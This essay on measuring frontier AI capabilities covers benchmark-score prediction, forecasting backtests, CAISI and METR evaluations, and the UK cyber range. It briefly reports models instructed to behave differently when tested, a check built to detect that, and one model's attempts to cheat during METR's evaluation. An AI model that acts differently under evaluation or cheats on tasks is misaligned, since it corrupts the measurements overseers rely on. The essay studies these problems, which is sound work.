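Suppose that each entry, in steps, is roughly a system's strength $u_m$ times a benchmark's sensitivity $v_b$. Nobody knows either set of numbers, so an algorithm called alternating least squares guesses one set, solves for the other, and then switches. If every sensitivity starts at 1, the best strength for each system is the average of its known entries, which is 1.33 for A, −1.33 for B and 0.75 for C. With those strengths held fixed, the best sensitivity for each benchmark is

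$$v_b = \frac{\sum_m u_m x_{mb}}{\sum_m u_m^2}$$

where $x_{mb}$ is the entry in steps and the sums cover the systems with a score on that benchmark. This gives 0.74 for X, 1.48 for Y and 0.75 for Z. The prediction for C on Z was 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 steps, or 70%, and is now 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56 steps, or 65%. Another round brings it to 0.50 steps, or 63%, where it settles. That is the answer we should expect, because both of C's known entries are half of A's, and A's entry on Z is 1.

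If C's developer had trained it heavily on the subject of Z, its real score might be 90%. The algorithm would still predict 63%, because the other eight scores show no sign of the special training.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, built a larger version called BenchPress. It converts percentages to log-odds and puts every benchmark on a common spread. It then predicts each entry as

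$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \text{overall level} + \text{system offset} + \text{benchmark offset} + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

with a penalty on extreme values of $u$ and $v$, and converts the result back to a percentage. The authors chose two products because the error on hidden scores was lowest with two and rose when they added more. The ECI equation has almost the same form in log-odds, with one product and a level for each benchmark.

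### How large the errors are

The main BenchPress table, from May 2026, covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks and has scores for 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 percentage points, compared with about 10 points for guessing each benchmark's average. On a larger table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the BenchPress error was 4.4 points.

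No method could reduce this median error of 4.6 points to zero, because a score can change by 1 to 3 points between identical runs by chance, and by more than 5 points when the testing software changes. The median also doesn't show how large the worst errors were. To capture 90% of the hidden scores, the prediction intervals had to be about 27 points wide on average.

Accuracy also depends on the algorithm. *Can We Predict Performance of Large Models Across Vision-Language Tasks?* (2025) uses probabilistic matrix factorization, a related technique, to predict scores for models that handle images. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried a simple version of it on their own table, the median error was about 8 points.

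They also asked GPT-5.5 to predict hidden scores from the results of the five most similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points when it was given the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 when they replaced the names with labels. GPT-5.5 may have memorized some of the published scores that go with those names, so the lower error is weak evidence that it could predict unpublished scores.

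For thresholds, the order of the systems may matter more than their exact scores. BenchPress put 84% of pairs in the right order, and 92% of pairs whose true scores differed by at least five points. It did less well at the top of the ranking. On the median benchmark, the predicted top tenth contained only 72% of the systems that belonged there, even though many of the scores used to make the list were measured rather than predicted.

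Hiding entire models makes the problem harder. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) does this on a matrix of 83 models and 49 benchmarks. With 15 benchmarks as inputs, its new method had 23% lower error than kernel ridge regression, an established technique. But kernel ridge regression did about as well as guessing each benchmark's average, so the improvement over that guess was modest. The study uses root-mean-square error, which penalizes large misses much more heavily than median error does.

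### Predicting newly released models

Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a backtest on 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1. For each one, they fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, revealed a few of the new model's scores and predicted the others. The median error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

The last figure overstates how accurate the predictions are, because the calculation counts every revealed score as an error of zero. Grok 3 Beta had 21 scores. With ten revealed, the median of the 21 errors is roughly the smallest error among the 11 hidden scores, and the reported figure is 0.5 points. The zeros distort the median less for models with many scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 79, and its median error fell only from 7.0 points with five revealed to 5.7 with ten.

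The backtest is also a little easier than the real task was, because it selects earlier models by release date but does not filter their scores by publication date. An older model's row can therefore include results that an analyst working on the day of the new model's release would not have had, even results on benchmarks that did not exist at the time.

Errors were often larger for models that marked an advance. With only one score revealed, the median error was 14.0 points for GPT-5 and 4.3 for GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model released around the same time. With five revealed, the median error was 7.2 points for DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model. These are individual cases, but they fit the BenchPress paper's warning that the method can't reliably predict a model whose pattern of scores has no close match in the table. The paper also says it does not try to predict a truly stronger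 model from weaker ones alone.

### Two backtests of capability forecasts

Ho and colleagues asked what their method would have forecast at the start of September 2024. A straight line fitted to the frontier up to then slightly underestimated the frontier over the following year. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, such as o1 or o3, and nothing in the earlier trend indicated that these models were coming. They deliberately chose this unfavorable date, so the result shows how the forecast performs when the method of building models changes. It would probably perform better in a year without such a change.

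In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods on 38 models. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then fitted it to the oldest two and predicted the third, and finally fitted it to the oldest three and predicted the fourth.

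Some methods predicted benchmark scores directly from the release date or the computing power used in training. Others first predicted a general measure of ability. This was either the Elo rating, which is calculated from people's votes between pairs of answers, or the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation in them. The table gives the root-mean-square errors for frontier models in percentage points.

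| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Few of the 38 models were at the frontier when they were released, so the differences between the better methods may be due to chance. The team used the Elo route for its published forecasts because almost every frontier model had a rating. For early 2026, it forecast a score of 54% on SWE-bench Verified for models with simple tools and 87% for models with the best publicly known tools.

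Those two forecasts differ by 33 points, more than three times the error in the backtest. The backtest also used six benchmarks of questions and instructions, whereas the forecasts were about agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. The backtest therefore gives only limited reason to trust the forecasts. The team warned that the forecasts might be too low because they did not account for models that use more computing power while answering.

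### Simulating a sudden acceleration

Ho and colleagues used simulation to test how soon their scale would reveal a doubling in the pace of progress. They simulated models whose abilities rose steadily until a chosen date and faster afterwards, while benchmark difficulty kept rising at the old rate. They added random noise to the scores and fitted the scale to them without using the true abilities. They then fitted two straight lines to the estimated frontier, placing the break where the fit was best. They counted an acceleration as detected if the later line was steeper than the earlier one by more than a set ratio.

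When all models sped up and noise was moderate, the method detected a doubling within two to three months. Raising the noise from half its baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was slower still if only a quarter of the models sped up.

The alarms were much less reliable than this speed suggests. In simulated worlds where the pace never changed, the method still raised an alarm in 38% of runs on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. Suppose that an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance of a real doubling, and that the method detects every real one. After an alarm, the chance that the pace really has doubled is

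$$\frac{0.10 \times 1}{0.10 \times 1 + 0.90 \times 0.38} = 23\%$$

It would be 44% with the lowest false-alarm rate and 17% with the highest. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, which seems right.

On the real scores, the method put the break in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 capability units a year. The method raised no alarm because the ratio was 1.95, just below the cut-off of 2. A slightly lower cut-off would have caught this change but also produced more false alarms.

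The simulated models have only one ability, and the simulated benchmarks get harder at a steady rate. The experiment therefore can't settle whether the real acceleration came partly from new benchmarks that suited reasoning models.

### Estimating a score from a few questions

Evaluators can also skip most of a benchmark's questions and estimate the full score from the rest. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this on eight safety benchmarks with 192 models. These benchmarks measure behavior, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, but the same approach works for tests of ability.

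An adaptive test chooses each question according to the answers so far. In the logistic model, the information that a question gives about a test-taker is

$$I = a^2 P(1-P)$$

where $a$ is the steepness of the question's curve and $P$ the test-taker's chance of success. At a 50% chance, $P(1-P)$ is 0.25, and at 95% it is 0.0475. A question at the right level is therefore worth about five that are too easy. After each answer, the test updates its estimate of the model and picks the most informative question left.

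The researchers fitted the questions' difficulties and slopes to a random 75% of the models and tested the method on the other 25%, repeating this 20 times. On three of the eight benchmarks, ten adaptively chosen questions estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones, and the rankings closely matched those from the full benchmarks (correlations of 0.92 to 0.94). The advantage shrank as the tests got longer, and with 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight.

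Ten questions still leave a lot of uncertainty for a threshold decision. If each has a slope of 1.1 per step and a 50% chance of a correct answer, their total information is about 3, so the standard error is 1/√3, or 0.58 steps. One standard error either way covers expected scores from about 35% to 65%. Steeper questions would narrow this range, but estimates of steepness are unreliable when few models have taken the test. When the researchers used half of the models to pick the 25 steepest questions on AdvBench, one of the eight benchmarks, those questions kept only 28% of their apparent steepness in the other half. A prior that discouraged extreme slopes raised this to 68%.

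A short test can work well for models like those used to build it but fail for a new model that outperforms them. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* compares 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks. Taking a random sample of questions and fitting a regression beat most of the more elaborate ones. All the methods depended on similarity between models, and they were much less accurate when predicting models stronger than those they were fitted to. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that their short tests may stop being informative for future models. They also acknowledge that reproducing a benchmark's score does not show that the benchmark predicts safe behavior in use.

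### Hidden scores and missing scores

A hold-out test can only use scores that somebody chose to publish. Suppose that developers withhold any result more than 5 points below what a system's other scores would suggest. The test would never include such a result, so it could show a small error and no bias, even though every withheld result would be more than 5 points below its prediction.

The BenchPress data have a related problem. Of the 181 models left after merging duplicates, Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only the 84 with enough scores. A restricted or little-known system with three published results would have been excluded. Selective publication by developers could also matter, but the paper gives conflicting figures for how many scores came from developers. According to one passage, about half of the scores came from sources other than the model's own developer. According to another,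 about four in five came from the developer's own materials.

Researchers could reduce this problem by running tests whose results nobody had planned to publish. They could pick missing results at random, run those tests and compare the scores with the predictions. The sample would have to include systems that developers normally restrict, so developers would need to cooperate. Researchers could also hide known scores in the pattern in which real ones are missing, such as all the hacking results of the newest models. This would be a harder test than hiding scores at random, but it still could not reveal what developers had withheld.

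### Measuring reliability at a threshold

A low average error doesn't show that a method can tell which systems are above a threshold, because that also depends on how close their scores are to it. If the errors are roughly normal, a 90% interval 27 points wide corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 points. With a threshold of 60%, a system with a predicted score of 75% then has a 97% chance of being above it, and one with a predicted score of 62% has a 60% chance. Almost any method would look accurate if it were tested mostly on systems far from the threshold.

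Interval coverage is the share of hidden results that fall inside their prediction intervals, and for 90% intervals it should be close to 90%. To set its intervals, BenchPress gives each prediction a risk score, based partly on how much different methods disagree about it, and then finds the multiple of the risk score that would have covered 90% of the errors on other hidden scores. If that multiple is 3 and a new prediction has a risk score of 4.5, the interval extends 13.5 points either way. In a separate check on 23 well-covered benchmarks, BenchPress's 80% intervals contained very nearly 80% of the hidden scores.

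Intervals can have good coverage overall but poor coverage for the systems that matter most. Suppose that 5% of the hidden results belong to record-holders and that only 40% of those fall inside their intervals. Overall coverage would still be 90% if the intervals contained about 93% of the other results. Researchers should therefore report coverage separately for new record-holders and for systems near the threshold. They should also report the width of the intervals, because very wide intervals can have good coverage without being useful.

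They should also count the misses and false alarms. Here is an invented test with 200 hidden results, 20 of them above the threshold.

| | Predicted above | Predicted below |
|---|---|---|
| Really above | 12 | 8 |
| Really below | 6 | 174 |

The method classifies 186 of the 200 systems correctly, or 93%. But it misses 8 of the 20 systems above the threshold, a miss rate of 40%, and wrongly flags 6 of the other 180, a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Both rates depend on the cut-off, so a useful report would give them at several cut-offs.

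Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report something similar for a different problem. They instructed models to behave more cautiously when being tested, then looked for answer patterns that would reveal this. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 10%, their main check missed 10% of the runs in which a model changed its behavior only in its weakest category. It missed 65% of the runs in which a model changed its behavior on every question, a difference that an overall detection rate would have hidden.

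Showing that a method rarely misses systems that cross a dangerous threshold takes more cases than anyone is likely to have. If a method caught all of the first ten systems to cross, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 10%, it would have to catch 29 in a row.

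## Measurements by outside evaluators

An evaluator that runs every test itself doesn't have to rely on the scores that developers choose to publish. It can also give each system the same tools and computing budget, which makes the results comparable. The results still have gaps, because outside evaluators have limited staff, can't always get access, and use tests that become too easy for the best systems.

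### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to these benchmarks in advance, so it could not leave one out because of the result.

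CAISI fits the logistic curve to the results for individual questions:

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ solves question } j) = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's capability and $\delta_j$ is the question's difficulty. The equation has no slope, so it assumes every question separates strong models from weak ones equally well. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts well. It also avoids estimating thousands of slopes from 35 models. But a badly written question that strong models fail as often as weak ones then counts as much as a good one.

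CAISI gave each domain the same weight, and each benchmark the same weight within its domain. If every problem had counted equally instead, the 285 hacking challenges in one benchmark would have counted nearly ten times as much as the 30 problems in one of the mathematics tests. Equal weights are still a judgement about what matters, and someone applying a cyber threshold has no reason to give mathematics as much weight as hacking.

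One of V4's nine scores is partly a prediction. CAISI had V4's results for only a subset of the hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond, so it used the fitted model to estimate a score of 32% on the full set. In principle, V4's results on the subset show its ability, other models' results show how hard the remaining challenges are, and the equation gives V4's chance of solving each one. The estimate adds no evidence beyond the subset results. It is the table's only hacking score for V4, and CAISI gives no margin of error for it.

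### What a gap of 460 points means

On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. It put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 and V4 at 800, a difference of 460 points, so the odds differ by a factor of

$$3^{460/200} = 3^{2.3} \approx 12.5$$

If V4 has a 50% chance of solving a question, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance. If V4 has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 has a 58% chance. Each model's score has a 95% interval of ±28 points, so if the errors are independent, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a question are probably between about 10 and 16 times V4's.

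The benchmark totals make the two models look much closer. GPT-5.5 scored 71% on CTF-Archive-Diamond and V4 scored 32%, so their odds differ only about fivefold. The gap shrinks because a total averages over easy and hard questions. For example, if V4 had a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of a test's questions and a 10% chance on the other half, it would score 50%. Multiplying its odds on every question by 12.5 would raise those chances to 99% and 58%, and the total to 79%. The odds for the total would rise by a factor of less than four.

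### A lag of eight months or two

CAISI also expresses the gap as the time since American models reached the same level. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

Both figures can be right without DeepSeek having misreported anything. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, to check its own setup. The six-month difference comes mostly from the choice of benchmarks and is far larger than the statistical error. If GPT-5 was at about 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1260 about eight months later, the American frontier was gaining about 58 points a month. V4's margin of error of 28 points then equals about half a month of progress.

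The choice between DeepSeek's figures and CAISI's could decide whether a rule applies to V4. If a government required extra safeguards for any model at least as capable as Opus 4.6, V4 would be at or near the threshold on DeepSeek's figures. On CAISI's scale it falls 199 points short, which means its odds of answering any given question correctly are about a third of Opus 4.6's.

Other ways of stating the gap can make it look smaller. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by 3% in October. That figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single set of tests, LiveBench. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between the Chinese model GLM 5.3 and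 Claude Opus 5.5. The two estimates concern different models, but both could be right for the same pair, because gaining a few points near the top of a test can take months.

### Whether non-public tests drive the gap

One objection to the eight-month figure is that V4 does worst on tests that outsiders can't inspect. CAISI's scores for V4 and Opus 4.6 partly support this objection.

| Benchmark | Access to the questions | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
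|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Not public | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Not public | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | From a university's hacking platform | 46% | 32%, estimated |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Public | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Public | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 91% | 90% |
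| Three mathematics tests, average | Public | 94% | 96% |

V4 is far behind on the first three benchmarks and about level on most of the others. If we count only these nine benchmarks, the equal-weight rule gives the first three half of the total weight and the two non-public ones 30%. Their real influence is larger, because mathematics tests on which both models score about 95% provide little information about which is better.

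Outsiders can't check the non-public questions for errors or for a format that happens to suit American models. CAISI is also part of the US Department of Commerce, which is not a neutral party. NIST announced CAISI's first report on DeepSeek, in 2025, under the headline *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

But a developer can't train on questions it has never seen, so a large gap on non-public tests may mean that the public scores are inflated. The table doesn't show whether they are, because the non-public tests are also harder, which leaves more room for a gap. ExploitBench, which tests models on exploiting known software flaws, helps here because it is hard but public. GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, scored 21% on it in CAISI's July run, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 41% for GPT-5.5.

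The UK government's AI Security Institute also found a lag well over two months when it compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 narrow tests of hacking skill. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that V4 scored between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were about eight and five months older. These tests measure only hacking, but the results make it unlikely that secrecy or CAISI's choices explain the whole gap. V4 probably lagged by more than half a year on difficult tasks with many steps. CAISI's science and mathematics tests were mostly too easy to show whether V4 lagged Opus 4.6 at all.

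### Later assessments by CAISI

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released the previous December. That lag of about six months is two months shorter than V4's, but it doesn't establish that China gained ground, because CAISI had changed its test suite. It had added ExploitBench and dropped ARC-AGI-2, which removed the whole domain of abstract reasoning, where V4 had done badly. Either the models or the suite could account for the shorter lag, and CAISI does not separate the two. Committing to a suite in advance prevents selection of benchmarks within one report, but comparing reports requires using the same suite each time.

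CAISI's July assessment filled some important gaps. Z.ai had published no hacking results for GLM-5.2, and CAISI rated its cyber capability on par with that of Opus 4.6. CAISI also tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the filters used on their public or partner versions, although the models still had their trained-in refusals. Ordinary testers can't test models without these filters, which is why Vals AI got so few usable answers from Claude Fable 5 on biology and cybersecurity.

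Some scores are still missing. V4 has no ExploitBench score. The hosting arrangements for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, allowed only some of the tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) therefore based the model's overall cyber score on the 41 ExploitBench tasks alone, and gave that score a wider confidence interval than other models' scores.

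Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because a model can be better at one kind of hacking than another. In CAISI's July table, Mythos Preview scored higher than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench (57% to 41%) but lower on CTF-Archive-Diamond (66% to 71%). An analyst who had only one of these benchmarks would be confident about which model ranked higher, but the answer would depend on the benchmark.

CAISI said in May that it would soon publish a fuller account of its method. The July report's one-page appendix explains that the trend lines use only models that set a record for their country, starting with OpenAI's o1. It doesn't explain how the equal weights enter the fit or how CAISI calculates the error bars. Outsiders can rerun Epoch's index from its public code, but they can't reproduce CAISI's scale from these reports.

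### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's time horizon is expressed in units of time, which are easier to grasp than points on CAISI's scale. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. To find it, METR first timed people with the relevant expertise on each task, then gave the same tasks to the models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reports that the experts' time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed.

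The fit uses the logistic curve again, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\bigr)$$

Here $t$ is the time a task takes a skilled person, $h$ is the model's horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. CAISI estimates each question's difficulty from the models' answers, whereas METR takes it from the human times. If a model had a 4-hour horizon and each doubling of task length halved its odds of success, it would complete 80% of 1-hour tasks, 50% of 4-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. It would fall well short of a threshold that required 80% reliability on 4-hour tasks.

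In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI systems rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. He reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 systems, fitting a curve that could bend to match the data. The curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for the systems than a two-minute one.

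Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A threshold of, say, 10 minutes would also be hard to apply, because a tiny change in ability could move a system across it. The revised curve predicted held-out results better than METR's.

METR's record has gaps even though a single organisation produces it. When METR (2026) introduced version 1.1 of its task suite in January, it recalculated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Of the others, some were no longer available, some would have needed different software to use tools, and some had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that METR may measure a new model late or skip it because its capacity is limited. The record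 is useful for tracking how far the frontier has moved, but it can't show how many systems have passed a given horizon.

### Why "at least 16 hours" is a censored measurement

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes version 1.1 as already "nearly saturated". METR then tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays The Decoder's report of the result, notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

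Statisticians call a measurement censored when it shows only that the true value lies beyond some limit, as when someone heavier than 150 kg steps on a bathroom scale that stops there. Five tasks are too few to measure a success rate, since even a system that completed all five would have a 95% interval from 48% to 100% for its success rate on tasks of that length. The fitted curve can produce an upper limit of 55 hours because it also uses results from shorter tasks. But that limit depends on the curve keeping its shape at lengths where there are almost no tasks, and Fithian's flat stretch shows that it doesn't always do so.

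Adding longer tasks is expensive. Timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work.

A lower bound can show that a system exceeds one threshold, but not that it falls below a higher one. The whole interval for Mythos Preview lies above 8 hours, so we can be fairly sure that the model exceeds that threshold. We can be less sure that it exceeds 12 hours than "at least 16 hours" suggests, because the interval extends down to 8.5 hours. If we treat 16 hours as the middle estimate and assume that the error is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the probability that the model exceeds 12 hours is about 80%. The result doesn't settle whether it exceeds 40 hours.

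A lower bound on a system's horizon still changes the probability that the horizon exceeds a higher threshold. Suppose an analyst starts with a 40% probability that the horizon is below 16 hours, 35% that it is between 16 and 40, and 25% that it is above 40. If the analyst then learns for certain that the horizon is at least 16 hours, the first probability falls to zero and the other two rise in proportion, to 58% and 42%. The probability that the horizon exceeds 40 hours has risen from 25% to 42%, although nobody has tested the system on enough tasks of that length.

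Trend estimates need similar care. In a statistical fit, an exact measurement contributes the probability density at the measured value, while a censored one contributes the probability of any value above its limit $L$:

$$\text{exact: } f(x) \qquad\qquad \text{censored: } 1 - F(L)$$

where $F(L)$ is the probability of a value below $L$. An analyst who enters the limit as if it were the measurement will tend to underestimate progress. If three successive record-holders have horizons of 4 hours, 8 hours and "at least 16 hours", typing in 16 produces a neat series of doublings. The last system's true horizon might be 40 hours, a fivefold jump.

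### Longer tasks and real research work

In November 2026 METR published results from a broader set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's reporting, says that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that required judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

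Longer tasks let a suite measure longer horizons, but the result still applies only to the kind of task in the suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for agents working alone on the company's own research tasks. In October they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Drawing a curve like METR's through the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models.

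Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such figures as evidence that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate how long a real research task AI can handle. The two horizons aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI's figures are its own estimates and its tasks and definition of success differ from METR's. But a difference between about 2 hours and at least 16 is too large to dismiss as noise, especially since OpenAI's figures are more recent. A threshold stated in hours should therefore specify the kind of work. An AI system could cross an 8-hour threshold on self-contained software tasks and still be far from it on research inside a company.

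### What developers allow evaluators to publish

CAISI downloaded V4 and GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own servers, so it didn't depend on either developer for access. Evaluators of closed models usually need the developer's cooperation. In June 2026, METR (2026) summarized its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had supplied confidential information, and its communications and legal team had to approve the text. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat.

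METR's November study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic had much deeper access but was published with redactions. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's acknowledgement that the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Even when an outside evaluator chooses the tests, the developer may still influence which results the public sees. The absence of alarming results in such a report is therefore weaker evidence of safety than their absence in a report on an open-weight model.

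### The UK institute's network range

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests whether a model can carry out an entire attack, as well as whether it can solve separate hacking puzzles. Its range "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines, and a full attack takes 32 steps. UK AISI and CAISI estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model normally gets ten attempts.

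*How good is Mythos?*, Point Estimate's independent analysis of the published results, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that GPT-5.5 completed it in 2. UK AISI and CAISI report that by July the two most reliable models had completed it 6 and 7 times, and Kimi K3 once.

Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty about a model's true success rate. The last column below gives the probability that the rate exceeds 50%, for an analyst who considered every rate equally likely before seeing the results. Both columns assume that the attempts are independent.

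| Attempts completed | 95% interval for the true rate | Chance that the true rate is above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | 0.05% |
| 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% | 0.6% |
| 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% | 3% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 11% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 73% |
| 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% | 89% |

The results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are far too close to rank the two. Even 3 and 6 completions are weak evidence of a difference, because if two equally good models completed nine attempts between them, the split would be at least that uneven about 37% of the time. A split of 1 and 7 is much stronger evidence, since equally good models would produce one at least that uneven only about 2% of the time.

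Counting only complete attacks also ignores how far each attempt got. Claude Opus 4.6 never completed the range, but its best attempt reached 28 of the 32 steps. An increase from zero completions to three may therefore exaggerate the improvement. The average step reached is a less noisy measure. It was 17 for Kimi K3, 11 for GLM-5.2, and 28.5 for the strongest American models.

Experts disagree about how large the spring's advance was. AISI (2026) counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. Point Estimate pooled public results from several cyber tests and put Mythos Preview less than a month ahead of the previous trend and GPT-5.5 a little over a month ahead, with wide uncertainty. Epoch's cyber index later put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead, using newer tests and, in part, a stronger version of the model. For a threshold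 defined as completing a whole attack, the trend matters less than the fact that one model had completed such an attack.

The institute's comparisons over time show open-weight models getting closer to the frontier. Clark reports that on the institute's narrow tests, recent open-weight models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lag was somewhat longer on the ranges.

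The reliability a threshold should require depends on the threat. An attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a model that usually succeeds, because a 10% success rate gives a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. On a real network, though, early failures might alert the defenders. The range has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route through the network that its designers built in. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from Kimi K3's single success that it can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone has directed it to and given it a way into the network. That success provides little evidence about whether it could break into a well-defended network.

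## How much a result changes with the conditions of the test

In each attempt on the UK institute's network range, a model can use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that it reads and writes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that larger token budgets raise scores on hacking tasks, so a lower limit would probably have produced fewer complete attacks from the same models. Every score depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing budget and further training that testers use to bring out what a system can do. Scores also depend on how testers mark refusals, cheating and faulty questions. The best way to measure these effects is to test one system twice and change only one condition.

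### One model on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its score compares a system's efficiency with that of human players. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, it scored 62.7% with the Standard harness (scaffold) and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model must record anything it will need later in visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for its models.

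The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, the score differs by 36 points between the two harnesses. The effort level greatly affects the score on the Standard harness but has almost no effect on the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every effort level, so a larger budget alone would probably not have closed the gap.

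OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to OpenAI, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation grew too long, so the model had to work out each game again at every turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra make its explanation credible.

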